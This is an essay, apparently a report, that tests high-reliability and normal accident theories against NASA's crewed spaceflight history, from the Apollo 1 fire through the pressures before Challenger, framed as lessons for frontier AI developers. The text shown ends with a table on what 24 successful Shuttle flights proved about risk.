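# NASA Human Spaceflight as a Test of High-Reliability Theory, and What It Teaches Frontier AI Developers

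## The two theories of accidents, and why NASA is a hard case for them

High-reliability theory is a body of research on organizations that run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began this work in the mid-1980s and came to call such organizations high-reliability organizations (HROs). Later writers have tried to work out what others could copy from them. The main rival is normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that certain technologies will sometimes fail catastrophically however well people run them. NASA has become a test case for both theories. It has capable engineers and elaborate safety procedures, but it has still lost three crews, in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and aboard the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and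 Columbia in 2003.

NASA is a hard case because it is unclear whether an organization can be highly reliable while it is still learning how its technology behaves. NASA flies people on only a few vehicles, and its engineers keep learning about each one for as long as it flies. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy AI models at or near the limit of current capability, also operate a technology that their own staff only partly understand, which is why this report compares them with NASA. Dietterich (2018) had already argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that where errors could be catastrophic, the people using AI and their machines must together function as a high-reliability organization (HRO).

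### What the Berkeley group found

Most research on accidents starts from a wreck. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started instead from organizations that looked likely to fail and had not. As Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they began with three: the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant belonging to the Pacific Gas and Electric Company. (An article by the three from 1987 lists the company's power grid instead of the plant.)

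The carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a ship that launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck with a young crew, almost all of whom leave within about forty months. To stop each landing jet, sailors must set four braking engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. USS Enterprise took its 250,000th landing while the researchers were aboard in April 1987. Those landings required roughly a million settings, and the ship had no recorded case of a wrong setting that lost an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought the entire fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

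Karl Weick joined the Berkeley project soon after it began and later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to reduce its findings to five habits. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) describe these habits as demanding collective skills and warn readers not to mistake them for a checklist. Some of their best examples are of people who lacked the habits. The 2007 edition examines a fire at Cerro Grande, New, Mexico, in May 2000, where a crew lit a planned burn of 300 acres, lost control of it and caused a billion dollars' worth of damage.

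Preoccupation with failure means treating even the smallest lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system. On the carriers, this habit is written into the Navy's flight manuals, which Rochlin and colleagues describe as a record of past errors, prohibiting actions known to have ended badly, with little advice on how to do the job well.

Reluctance to simplify is the habit of distrusting familiar labels. At Cerro Grande, the man in charge rated the difficulty of the burn as low to moderate, using a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that someone had wrongly posted on the Internet. On the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5, the same judgments would have totaled moderate to high, which required more firefighters and a more highly qualified leader. Weick and Sutcliffe also give an example from NASA, whose managers classed the debris that struck Columbia's wing during launch as "almost in-family",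 meaning largely analyzed and understood, when it was not.

Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening at the front line. As many as a dozen people in different parts of an aircraft carrier may listen as sailors call out the settings for a landing. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners hardly follow the words. They wait for departures from the routine and react almost instantly when they hear one.

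Commitment to resilience means that HROs expect errors and prepare to contain them. Carrier units normally work below capacity so that they can absorb the work of a unit that fails, and most officers know several jobs besides their own. Each task done in the center from which officers direct a battle has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on another ship, although no second room on the ship duplicates the whole center.

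Deference to expertise, finally, lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. The lowest-ranked sailor on a flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong. The opposite happened at Cerro Grande, where the burn's leader called at three in the morning for twenty fresh firefighters and a temporary dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

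### What the studied organizations had in common

These descriptions are persuasive, but they are weaker as evidence that the habits caused the good records, because the researchers picked organizations that already had good records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make this objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects cases this way. To separate the effect of the habits from luck and circumstance, researchers would need to study, just as closely, organizations that had the habits and failed anyway.

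Circumstance probably did matter. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, wrote in 1991 that HROs work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", and that their technical processes had become stable and well understood. Leveson and colleagues, who are mostly engineers, think this explains a good deal of the HROs' success. When they wrote, air traffic control had worked in essentially the same way for thirty years, and aircraft carriers had changed in only a few major respects in nearly seventy-five. Such an organization can use standard engineering methods to find and remove most of its hazards, and can check the results against long operating experience.

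It also gets a lot of practice. On a heavy day a carrier crew sets the braking engines 600 to 1,000 times, which works out to 150 to 250 landings. Practice on that scale needs steady funding. To save money, the Navy had cut two weeks from the pre-deployment training of one carrier the Berkeley team followed. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

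HROs also face pressure from the public. Rochlin later listed criteria for an HRO, and one is that the organization must stay reliable to keep its permission to operate. Another is that outsiders notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately. People who run a nuclear plant or an air traffic control center know that the public will take a major failure seriously.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the Berkeley team observed carriers in peacetime, when a carrier's main business was to launch and recover aircraft safely and the captain could delay flights in bad weather with little consequence. The junior sailor's famous authority is also limited to stopping a landing, which sends the jet around for another try in mostly empty sky. He needs no wider view of the system to make that decision, because stopping is nearly always the safe choice. By contrast, a pilot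 who breaks off a landing at a crowded airport may fly into the path of another aircraft.

Rochlin and colleagues called the carrier's environment the least stable of any they studied, but it is the crew that changes constantly. The technology changes slowly, and the Navy had been landing jets for decades by the time the researchers arrived. After 1946, carriers took on jets, angled decks and new landing systems, and crews had to learn all of it at sea, without books. But the Berkeley team did not study that period, and Roberts says that all three organizations took many years to reach the performance her colleagues observed. In the 1987 article, the three researchers expected the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier, to lose lives while it learned, unless it was remarkably lucky.

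So the founding studies are evidence about mature organizations. They don't show how safe an organization can be while it is still maturing, which is what matters for NASA.

### Normal accident theory

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's condition led to a crisis. He attributed such accidents to two properties of the system, which Roberto (2008) explains clearly in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*.

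Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system affect one another in ways that people do not expect and cannot easily see. On an assembly line, a broken machine leaves the next station without parts, and the cause is obvious. In a nuclear plant, one failed component can disturb several subsystems at once, and the operators have to work backward from confusing symptoms to the cause. Tight coupling is the extent to which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. A tightly coupled system has processes that cannot be delayed, a fairly rigid order of steps, one main way to reach the goal, and very little slack.

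Perrow put the two properties on the axes of a grid and placed whole industries in it.

| | Simple (linear) interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

The systems in the upper right of Perrow's chart are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that the combination spreads before anyone has worked out what it is. Perrow called the result a normal accident. He meant that such accidents follow from the design of the system and that good management cannot rule them out, not that they are frequent.

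Perrow's argument is most useful for explaining why adding safeguards may not make a system safer. A backup adds another component and more connections, which makes the system harder to understand. It may fail from the same cause as the part it protects. It also gives people confidence, which may lead them to take more risks. On Challenger, for example, each joint in the booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, but the two did not fail independently, and managers' belief in the second seal contributed to their decision to launch in the cold.

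The grid has not sorted industries well. Leveson and colleagues point out that nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident and that airliners crash very rarely, though Perrow put both in the most dangerous corner. He put manufacturing in the safest corner, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some placements from a rough idea of how often each system failed, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues also dispute his placement of space missions, saying that spacecraft designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs. Roberto reports a further problem, which Scott Snook raised in a study of American fighters that shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Coupling may change with the situation, so that a system is loosely coupled on most days and tightly coupled on the day of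 the accident.

Leveson and colleagues argue that proponents of both theories tend to assume that accidents begin with something breaking. Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA probe, crashed in 1999 with every part working as specified. Its legs gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its designers had intended, and shut off the engines while the probe was still descending. To catch the problem, someone had to consider how the legs and the software would behave together, not just check each part carefully. With a new vehicle, there may be no earlier flight to help engineers notice such an interaction.

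The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known comparison of the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found that high-reliability theorists believe leaders can put safety first, backups make up for failures, training and culture let people on the spot act well, and organizations learn from their mistakes. Perrow's side doubted each of these, partly because leaders have other goals and partly because people hide errors to escape blame. In one of Sagan's cases, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, one night during the Cuban missile crisis and set off a sabotage alarm. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan judged that the record fitted Perrow's theory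 better. But Leveson and colleagues note that one can read the same near-misses as proof of how well the defenses held, and it is hard to see what further near-miss would settle the matter.

### How NASA flies people

NASA's headquarters in Washington sets the goals of a crewed program and asks Congress each year for the money. Most of the work happens at field centers around the country. Johnson Space Center in Houston trains the astronauts and controls the flights, Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversees rockets and engines, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida prepares and launches the vehicles. Private contractors design and build most of the hardware, and their engineers often know a part better than anyone at NASA.

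A program manager coordinates this work and is responsible for the vehicle's cost, schedule and performance. Before each launch, contractors and NASA engineers certify their parts of the mission in a series of meetings called the flight readiness review. Each level reports its conclusions and open problems to the next, until senior managers decide whether to fly. If the vehicle does not meet a stated requirement, the program can issue a waiver, which is formal permission to fly anyway, with written reasons. Waivers are routine for an experimental vehicle because engineers write many requirements before they know how the hardware will behave. But a waiver is only as sound as its reasons, and senior managers can weigh only what the levels below choose to report.

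The Columbia accident investigators drew on both theories in 2003, and some scholars have since argued that NASA never met the conditions that made the original HROs possible. NASA had much less practice than a carrier crew gets. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in thirty years, and a carrier can handle more landings than that in one busy day. Stopping safely can also be harder for NASA. A launch director can halt a countdown and leave the vehicle on the pad, but a few seconds after ignition there may be no safe state to return to.

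NASA's goals also conflict. Leveson and colleagues describe field centers that compete to survive, and members of Congress who press for work, and therefore jobs, to go to centers in their own states, which leaves designers less freedom. Before the Columbia accident, Shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while their managers kept telling them that safety came first.

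## From Apollo engineering to Shuttle management, 1958–1981

The Apollo program, which landed the first people on the Moon in 1969, is NASA's best claim to have been a high-reliability organization. Howard McCurdy, a professor of public affairs who has written several books on space policy, argues in *The decay of NASA's technical culture* (1989) that NASA had an unusually good engineering culture in its first decade, built on in-house skill, hands-on work and extensive testing, and that forces at work since 1970 had eroded all three.

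The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), also thought NASA had become more bureaucratic by the 1970s, when it turned from designing new spacecraft at any expense to flying the same vehicle repeatedly on a tightening budget. But the board thought NASA's staff still held on to an image of the agency as a "perfect place", which they had formed during Apollo, after the conditions behind it had gone. The two accounts point to different remedies. If McCurdy is right, NASA needed its old habits back, whereas the board thought pride in those habits had made managers unable to accept criticism.

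### How Apollo's engineers worked

NASA's own engineers did enough of the work on Apollo to know whether the contractors were doing theirs properly. They ran tests, trained astronauts, operated spacecraft and kept some projects in house. *Lessons from the Past* (McCurdy, 2013) reports that one rocket scientist compared NASA and its contractors to a professor and his students. Managers also gave capable people a lot of freedom and allowed them to fail.

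Engineers could challenge the managers they worked for, as several retired managers explained at a public hearing of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in April 2003. Each subsystem of the spacecraft had a NASA engineer who worked day to day for the project manager but belonged to a separate engineering department under Max Faget. An engineer who disagreed with the project manager could go to Faget, who could take the matter to the director of the center. Aaron Cohen, who had managed Apollo's main spacecraft, called this a very good check and balance. This arrangement gave engineers less power than a sailor on a carrier's flight deck, who can stop operations himself. Robert Thompson, who ran the Shuttle program from 1970 to 1981, said that Faget could argue with him until midnight, but that nobody doubted who made the decision.

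These men were describing their own programs and remembered them fondly, but NASA's early projects had often gone badly. The first six Ranger probes, which were supposed to photograph the Moon, all failed, and Congress blamed the management. For Gemini, the crewed program that prepared the way for Apollo, NASA chose an Air Force missile, the Titan II, and half of its first twenty test flights fell short of expectations. Gemini's engineers designed an inflatable wing to bring the capsule down on land, then gave up and used parachutes. The program's cost rose more than 40 percent above early estimates.

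James Webb, NASA's administrator, responded by importing methods and officers from the Air Force's missile program. In a passage reprinted in *ASK Magazine* (2013), a NASA periodical, the historian Stephen Johnson credits two other men with much of the reform. George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, expanded ground testing and made the field centers adopt systems engineering, the discipline of making separately designed parts work together. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, introduced configuration management, under which nobody may change an agreed design until a board has considered how the change would affect the other parts, the cost and the schedule. One Apollo manager reportedly said that he could outvote the rest of his board.

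Johnson, in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, estimates that failure rates fell from around 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent for robotic spacecraft, and lower still for human flight. He credits systems engineering, backup components and tests that imitate the conditions of space. Engineers were also gaining experience, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Europe offers a rough comparison. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* reports that Europe's launcher organization adopted American management methods only haphazardly and was still losing rockets in 1969. When Europeans later applied the methods properly, they built a successful space agency.

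Marshall Space Flight Center was a partial exception. Wernher von Braun's team there avoided systems engineering, yet its Saturn rockets, which launched the Apollo crews, were highly reliable. Johnson argues that this was because the team had stayed together for nearly four decades and had spent three of them, in Germany and then the United States, testing rockets that often failed. Few organizations can spend decades learning from failed tests. Systems engineering made substantial progress at Marshall only after the Germans retired in the 1970s.

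In the 1960s NASA became more bureaucratic and more reliable at the same time, so the contrast between hands-on engineering and bureaucracy is too simple. McCurdy partly accepts this, arguing in *Inside NASA* that changes NASA made to reach the Moon later helped weaken its technical culture.

### Apollo 1 and Apollo 13

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the Apollo 1 capsule on its launch pad when they reported a fire. Smoke and flames killed them before they could get out or anyone could reach them. NASA's review board found, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, that the cabin held pure oxygen, in which things burn far more readily than in air, and many kinds of combustible material close to possible sources of ignition. Nobody had identified this severe hazard,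 even though NASA's engineers could inspect the cabin on the ground. It did not take an obscure chain of small failures of the sort Perrow described to cause the accident.

The investigators of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire concluded that poor engineering practice was the sole cause. In *NASA Cultures*, a collection of essays on the agency's accidents, the historian Alexander Brown sees a gap between the engineers who designed and managed the capsule and the technicians who built it. He also notes that the Challenger and Columbia investigators looked for causes in management and schedules as well as in engineering. Some of the apparent decline since Apollo may therefore come from investigators asking different questions. The 1967 investigators might well have found schedule pressure or poor communication if they had looked for it.

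After the fire, which killed three men, designers used less combustible materials and gave crews better means of escape and rescue. Later spacecraft carried ordinary air. George Jeffs, formerly Apollo's chief engineer at the contractor Rockwell, told the Columbia board that the capsule's new wiring was better than any he had seen in an airplane. Jones writes that reliability became a concern at every level after the fire, and that working-level engineers could challenge a design at any time. If he has the order right, NASA established some of Apollo's most admired habits only after the fire.

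Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) to advise on NASA's safety from outside the agency, but the panel has no power to stop a flight.

Apollo 13 fits Perrow's theory better. During a test before the April 1970 flight, workers applied too high a voltage to the thermostat switches in an oxygen tank, which fused them closed. The tank then overheated, damaging the insulation on the wires of a fan inside. On the way to the Moon, the wires short-circuited, and the tank caught fire, exploded and damaged the tank beside it. The review board blamed an unusual sequence of events and a deficient design. Extensive testing is one of the practices McCurdy most admires, but here a mistake in a test created the fault.

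The crew survived by using the lunar module, the small craft meant to land two of them on the Moon, as a lifeboat. This was a good example of the resilience that Weick and Sutcliffe look for in an HRO. Their survival also depended on timing, because a crew returning from a landing would already have discarded the lunar module.

### The bargain behind the Shuttle

NASA hoped to follow Apollo with a 12-person space station by 1975, then larger stations, a base on the Moon and an expedition to Mars. The Shuttle was originally meant to carry crews and supplies to the stations. President Nixon turned down the rest of the plan and told his officials to cut NASA's budget as far as was politically possible. The Shuttle was then the only human spaceflight program NASA could hope to start, and it had no station to visit, according to *The Accident* (2003), the first part of the board's report.

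NASA therefore defended the Shuttle as a way to save money. It argued that each launch would cost much less if one reusable vehicle carried every American satellite, whether commercial, scientific or military. The savings would come only if the Shuttle flew about 50 times a year, which required the military's business. The Department of Defense wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long and the ability to steer 1,100 miles to one side while returning to Earth. Steering that far required large triangular wings and a stronger heat shield.

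In May 1971 the White House budget office told NASA to expect at most $5 billion over five years for any new vehicle. According to Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), NASA offered to spend no more than a billion dollars a year on the Shuttle. That would pay for an orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, but not for a reusable booster to launch it. NASA then promised that it could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and that each flight would cost $7.7 million. Many people, especially in the budget office, knew that the studies behind such figures were too optimistic. Nixon approved the program in January 1972, partly because it would create jobs in important states in an election year.

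The need to save money shaped the Shuttle's design. NASA chose solid-fuel boosters, which no crewed spacecraft had used before, largely because they were cheaper to develop, although it expected them to cost more to operate. Once lit, a solid rocket burns until its fuel runs out. NASA also accepted a design with no escape system for the crew, because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than any earlier spacecraft.

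Little analysis supported that belief. Jones reports that an estimate during Apollo had put the chance of a successful mission below 5 percent, and that the NASA administrator, fearing that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", ended the work. Apollo crews then landed on six of their seven attempts, so the estimate was far too low. Thompson told the board that NASA had more or less given up on such statistics during Apollo, and that most of the Shuttle's systems could never be tested enough to produce meaningful data. His argument was reasonable, but without any estimate they trusted, NASA's leaders had nothing to check their own optimism about the Shuttle against.

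The heat shield was the third compromise. Apollo crews rode on top of the rocket, with a tough shield on the base of their capsule, while the Shuttle's orbiter rode beside its fuel tank and boosters, with fragile tiles over much of its surface. Milton Silveira, a former deputy manager of the orbiter project, told the board that the tiles had a glass coating and the design allowed no impacts on them. In practice the tiles could survive much damage, but a hole in the front edge of a wing would destroy the vehicle. Thompson said he would not have known how to design a wing that could survive a heavy blow there. Instead, the program required that nothing come off the forward part of the tank.

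Thompson rejected most of the board's account of how this design came about. "NASA built exactly the vehicle it wanted to build," he said. According to him, his engineers dropped the fully reusable design because it was a bad one, and wanted the sideways range for their own purposes, including emergencies during launch. Silveira, speaking alongside him, remembered changing the design to meet the Air Force's needs. Thompson had a reputation to defend, and Heppenheimer's history supports the board on the effect of the budget. But Thompson's testimony about the flight rate makes NASA look worse than the board did. Consultants had found that the more often the Shuttle flew, the less each flight cost, so they assumed 40 to 50 flights a year. Thompson said his program never expected more than 10 or 12, which, if true, means NASA won approval with a number its own managers did not believe.

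### Culture, money and testing

We cannot judge from the safety record alone whether NASA's culture declined. NASA flew people 27 times in Mercury, Gemini and Apollo and lost nobody in flight. If those spacecraft had been as dangerous as the Shuttle, which lost two crews in 135 missions, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the 27 flights without losing a crew.

There is also little sign that a new kind of manager had taken over by the time the Shuttle was designed. Cohen and Silveira had come from Apollo, and Jeffs said Rockwell kept the same people and procedures. Faget's engineers kept their separate line of appeal. Thompson even thought NASA managed the Shuttle better than Apollo, because the Shuttle program had a written collection of lessons from earlier programs. But in his own example, the Shuttle team overlooked an earlier program's lesson about testing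 the wire used in critical welds, and lost an expensive piece of test equipment.

McCurdy's strongest evidence is about NASA's dependence on contractors in a later period. In a 2006 survey, NASA's professional staff agreed by six to one that the agency had handed over too much basic engineering and science. But contractors had always done most of the work. Jeffs put their workforce at 40,000 on Apollo and up to 20,000 on the Shuttle. The important question is whether NASA kept enough skilled engineers to check them. The largest transfers of Shuttle work to contractors came only in the 1990s.

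McCurdy also examined 23 low-cost NASA projects from 1992 to 2005. All of those that followed the old practices succeeded, while half of those that broke two or more of his rules failed. One of the rules is that a project must have enough money for its complexity, so a comparison of 23 projects cannot separate the effect of good engineering habits from that of an adequate budget.

Between Apollo and the Shuttle, NASA's share of federal spending fell from almost 4 percent at its peak to about 1 percent in the 1970s. In 2002 dollars, its budget dropped from $24.7 billion in 1965 to $10.1 billion in 1975. Apollo's managers had budget disappointments too, such as when Kennedy refused Webb extra funds for Gemini and when Congress cut NASA's appropriation by 3 percent. But presidents and Congress kept paying for Apollo's goal, and the managers did not have to promise that it would save money.

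The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *NASA Cultures* that years of scarce resources turned Apollo's technical culture into a "culture of production", which valued efficiency, deadlines and obedience to rules. It seems most plausible that the loss of money came first and the change in culture followed. This also means that managers could not have restored the old culture just by asking people to care more about safety.

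The lack of money probably did its most direct damage by limiting testing. In the 1960s, the Air Force was developing the Titan II as a missile, so engineers could watch it fail repeatedly before Gemini's astronauts flew on it. For the Shuttle, NASA tested the main parts separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the whole vehicle. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the Shuttle carried a crew on its first orbital flight, and its fixed budget gave NASA an obvious reason to skip an uncrewed one.

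In March 1979, NASA moved Columbia from the factory in California to Florida with only 24,000 of its 30,000 tiles in place, so that it would still seem to be on schedule. Problems with the tiles and engines kept it on the ground for two more years. John Young and Robert Crippen took it into orbit on April 12, 1981, and landed two days later. Inspectors found that excess pressure from the igniting boosters had caused slight damage, that 16 tiles were missing and that 148 others were damaged.

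## Declaring the Space Shuttle operational, 1982–1986

Columbia made three more test flights in the fifteen months after its first. The second flight ended early because a fuel cell failed. The fourth ended at Edwards Air Force Base in California on July 4, 1982, with President Reagan watching. The base's *This week in Edwards history* (2018) puts the crowd at about 500,000.

Reagan compared the landing to the golden spike that completed the first transcontinental railroad. "The test flights are over," he said, according to the Reagan Library transcript (1982). From the next flight, the Shuttle would be "fully operational" and ready to provide economical and routine access to space for science, business and national security.

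### Who needed an operational Shuttle

NASA had promised customers cheap launches, and they were now waiting. According to AmericaSpace's *'What's Tab November?'* (2014), declaring the Shuttle operational was supposed to open it to the military and to commercial customers at home and abroad. A national space policy released on the day of the landing made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civil government payloads.

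NASA also needed the "operational" label in its dealings with Congress, because an agency that wants money for its next big program has a reason to say the last one is finished. In May 1982 James Beggs, NASA's administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that his highest priority was to finish developing the Shuttle and make it operational. Sixteen months later, he cited the Shuttle's operational status when he argued for a space station.

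Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office after the Challenger accident, said that the word "operational" had fooled nobody inside the program but had sent the public the wrong signal. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) suggested in its 1986 report that managers may have forgotten that the Shuttle was still in a research and development phase, partly because it had flown successfully so far. Truly may well be right about what engineers believed, but they still had to work to a schedule based on the assumption that the Shuttle was ready for routine service.

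### More flights for the same staff

In 1980, according to a history published by NASA, the agency projected that the Shuttle might fly every week within five years. In the three years after the test flights, it flew about once every two months. By 1985 NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, a number the Rogers Commission doubted it could have flown.

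Nine flights were already straining the program. During the test flights, staff had checked and rechecked every detail, which was slow but suited an experimental vehicle. Frequent flights required standard procedures, a stock of spare parts and more training equipment. NASA tried to put these in place with the same people who were preparing more missions, using only the time and money left over from the flights. The program was therefore losing the close checking of the test flights before it had the support that a routine service needs.

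Spare parts were the clearest example. NASA needed 50,000 items in stock to support 12 flights a year, but only 32,000 had arrived by the time the stock should have been complete. In October 1985 it cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers in Houston said they needed for the orbiters' parts and supplies. Technicians made up for the shortage by taking parts from one orbiter to use in another. Of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger required before its last flight, they obtained 45 this way, including a fuel cell. Swapping parts this way doubled the work and gave people more chances to damage both vehicles. The head of Shuttle engineering at Kennedy Space Center thought the shortage would have brought the program "to our knees" in the spring of 1986.

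Crews were also running short of training time. NASA's two simulators could prepare crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Henry Hartsfield, the pilot of the fourth test flight, had told the crowd on July 4 that the country now had a fully operational space transportation system. In 1986 he told the commission that one of that year's crews would have had to average 31 hours in the simulator, and a second crew 33 hours, presumably per week, to finish their required training. He called this ridiculous. At Kennedy, some contract workers worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident on January 6, 1986, when the Shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned liftoff.

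Customers made the schedule harder to keep. When satellite owners asked to move to a later flight, NASA usually agreed and never charged the penalties it was entitled to. One such request changed the cargo of four flights. Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning in Houston, said he spent more than half his time on unimportant items that arrived late, such as an experiment with chicken eggs. His colleague Leonard Nicholson said they had complained to headquarters, but the political advantages of late changes outweighed their objections.

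NASA also added people to flights late, including Senator Jake Garn, who flew in April 1985, and Representative Bill Nelson, who flew in January 1986. NASA added Nelson to a crew of seven about two months before the planned launch. To make room, it moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the satellite maker Hughes, to Challenger's next mission, where he died with six others, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe.

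The two-man test crews had ejection seats, but passengers like these had no means of escape during launch. NASA provided none because it had concluded that after the test flights "all unknowns would be resolved", according to the commission's account quoted in Big Think.

### Problems found too late, and problems reclassified

Scott Johnson's *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012) lists several serious incidents from this supposedly routine period. In December 1983, two computers failed as a crew prepared to return, and leaking fuel caught fire in the rear of the orbiter during landing. In April 1985, a brake locked and burst a tire. That July, problems with temperature sensors caused a main engine to shut down less than six minutes after launch, though the crew still reached orbit.

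Engineers needed time between flights to learn from such incidents. They held the flight readiness review for Challenger's last mission while the previous mission was still in orbit, so they could not consider anything that went wrong on it. When that Shuttle landed, its brakes turned out to have major damage. NASA had suspended landings in Florida after the tire burst in 1985, and Challenger was to be the first Shuttle to land there again. The engineer in charge of the brakes heard about the new damage the day before Challenger launched, but did not learn how bad it was until two days after the accident. Inspectors also found new damage to the booster seals, again too late for the formal review.

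Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, described a slower kind of change in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report. Inspectors had found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump in the main engines. NASA's original rule, like the one for aircraft engines, let a part run for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA instead let the blades run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first found a crack. Some experiments then produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

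Defenders of the new limit said that a blade had failed only if it broke right through. They argued that cracks grew slowly enough for technicians to find and replace cracked blades between flights, so cracking was a maintenance problem and did not threaten a flight. Feynman allowed that this might be true. Three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But nobody had shown that a crack could never grow fast enough to break a blade during a mission.

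Feynman found a much better attitude among the people who checked the Shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. This resembles the preoccupation with failure that Weick and Sutcliffe describe, so NASA's habits had not decayed everywhere. But managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

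### One in 100, or one in 100,000

Feynman's best-known finding was that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000.

The higher estimate came mostly from experience with earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and 121 of them had failed, about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts with great care, but he did not think 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle flight used two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

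IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the lower estimate to a legal requirement that the White House review the danger before NASA could launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe, from the Shuttle. The J. H. Wiggins Company, which did the earliest study, noted that other solid rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the study decided that the Shuttle's boosters would be more reliable and told the company to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, complained that this disregarded the data and put the rate at about 1 in 100.

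NASA then did its own analysis at Johnson Space Center. Its staff went through worksheets of possible failures and rated each one. They rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints as "remote", which a separate table defined as 1 in 100,000, a number not based on any measurement. Five weeks after Challenger was lost to this kind of failure, Milton Silveira, by then NASA's chief engineer, told a House committee that the real risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". When asked how NASA had arrived at such figures, he said by engineering judgment.

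NASA had some reason to distrust statistical risk estimates, since the one made for Apollo had been far too pessimistic. But if the data were too thin to support a failure probability of 1 in 100, they were also too thin to support 1 in 100,000.

The split between engineers and managers was also less clear than Feynman's summary suggests. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Feynman worked out his own figure from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equal to roughly 500 missions for one engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems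 engineers already knew about.

### What 24 successes proved

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and managers often cited past flights as evidence that the next would be safe. To estimate how strong this evidence was, suppose that each flight independently has the same probability *p* of ending in a loss. The probability of *n* flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

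| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 4 flights without a loss | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 85% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.98% |

A vehicle that fails once in 100 flights will usually survive 24 of them, so the Shuttle's record was consistent with the engineers' estimate. Someone who first thought the engineers' and managers' estimates equally likely should have been only about 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate after those flights.

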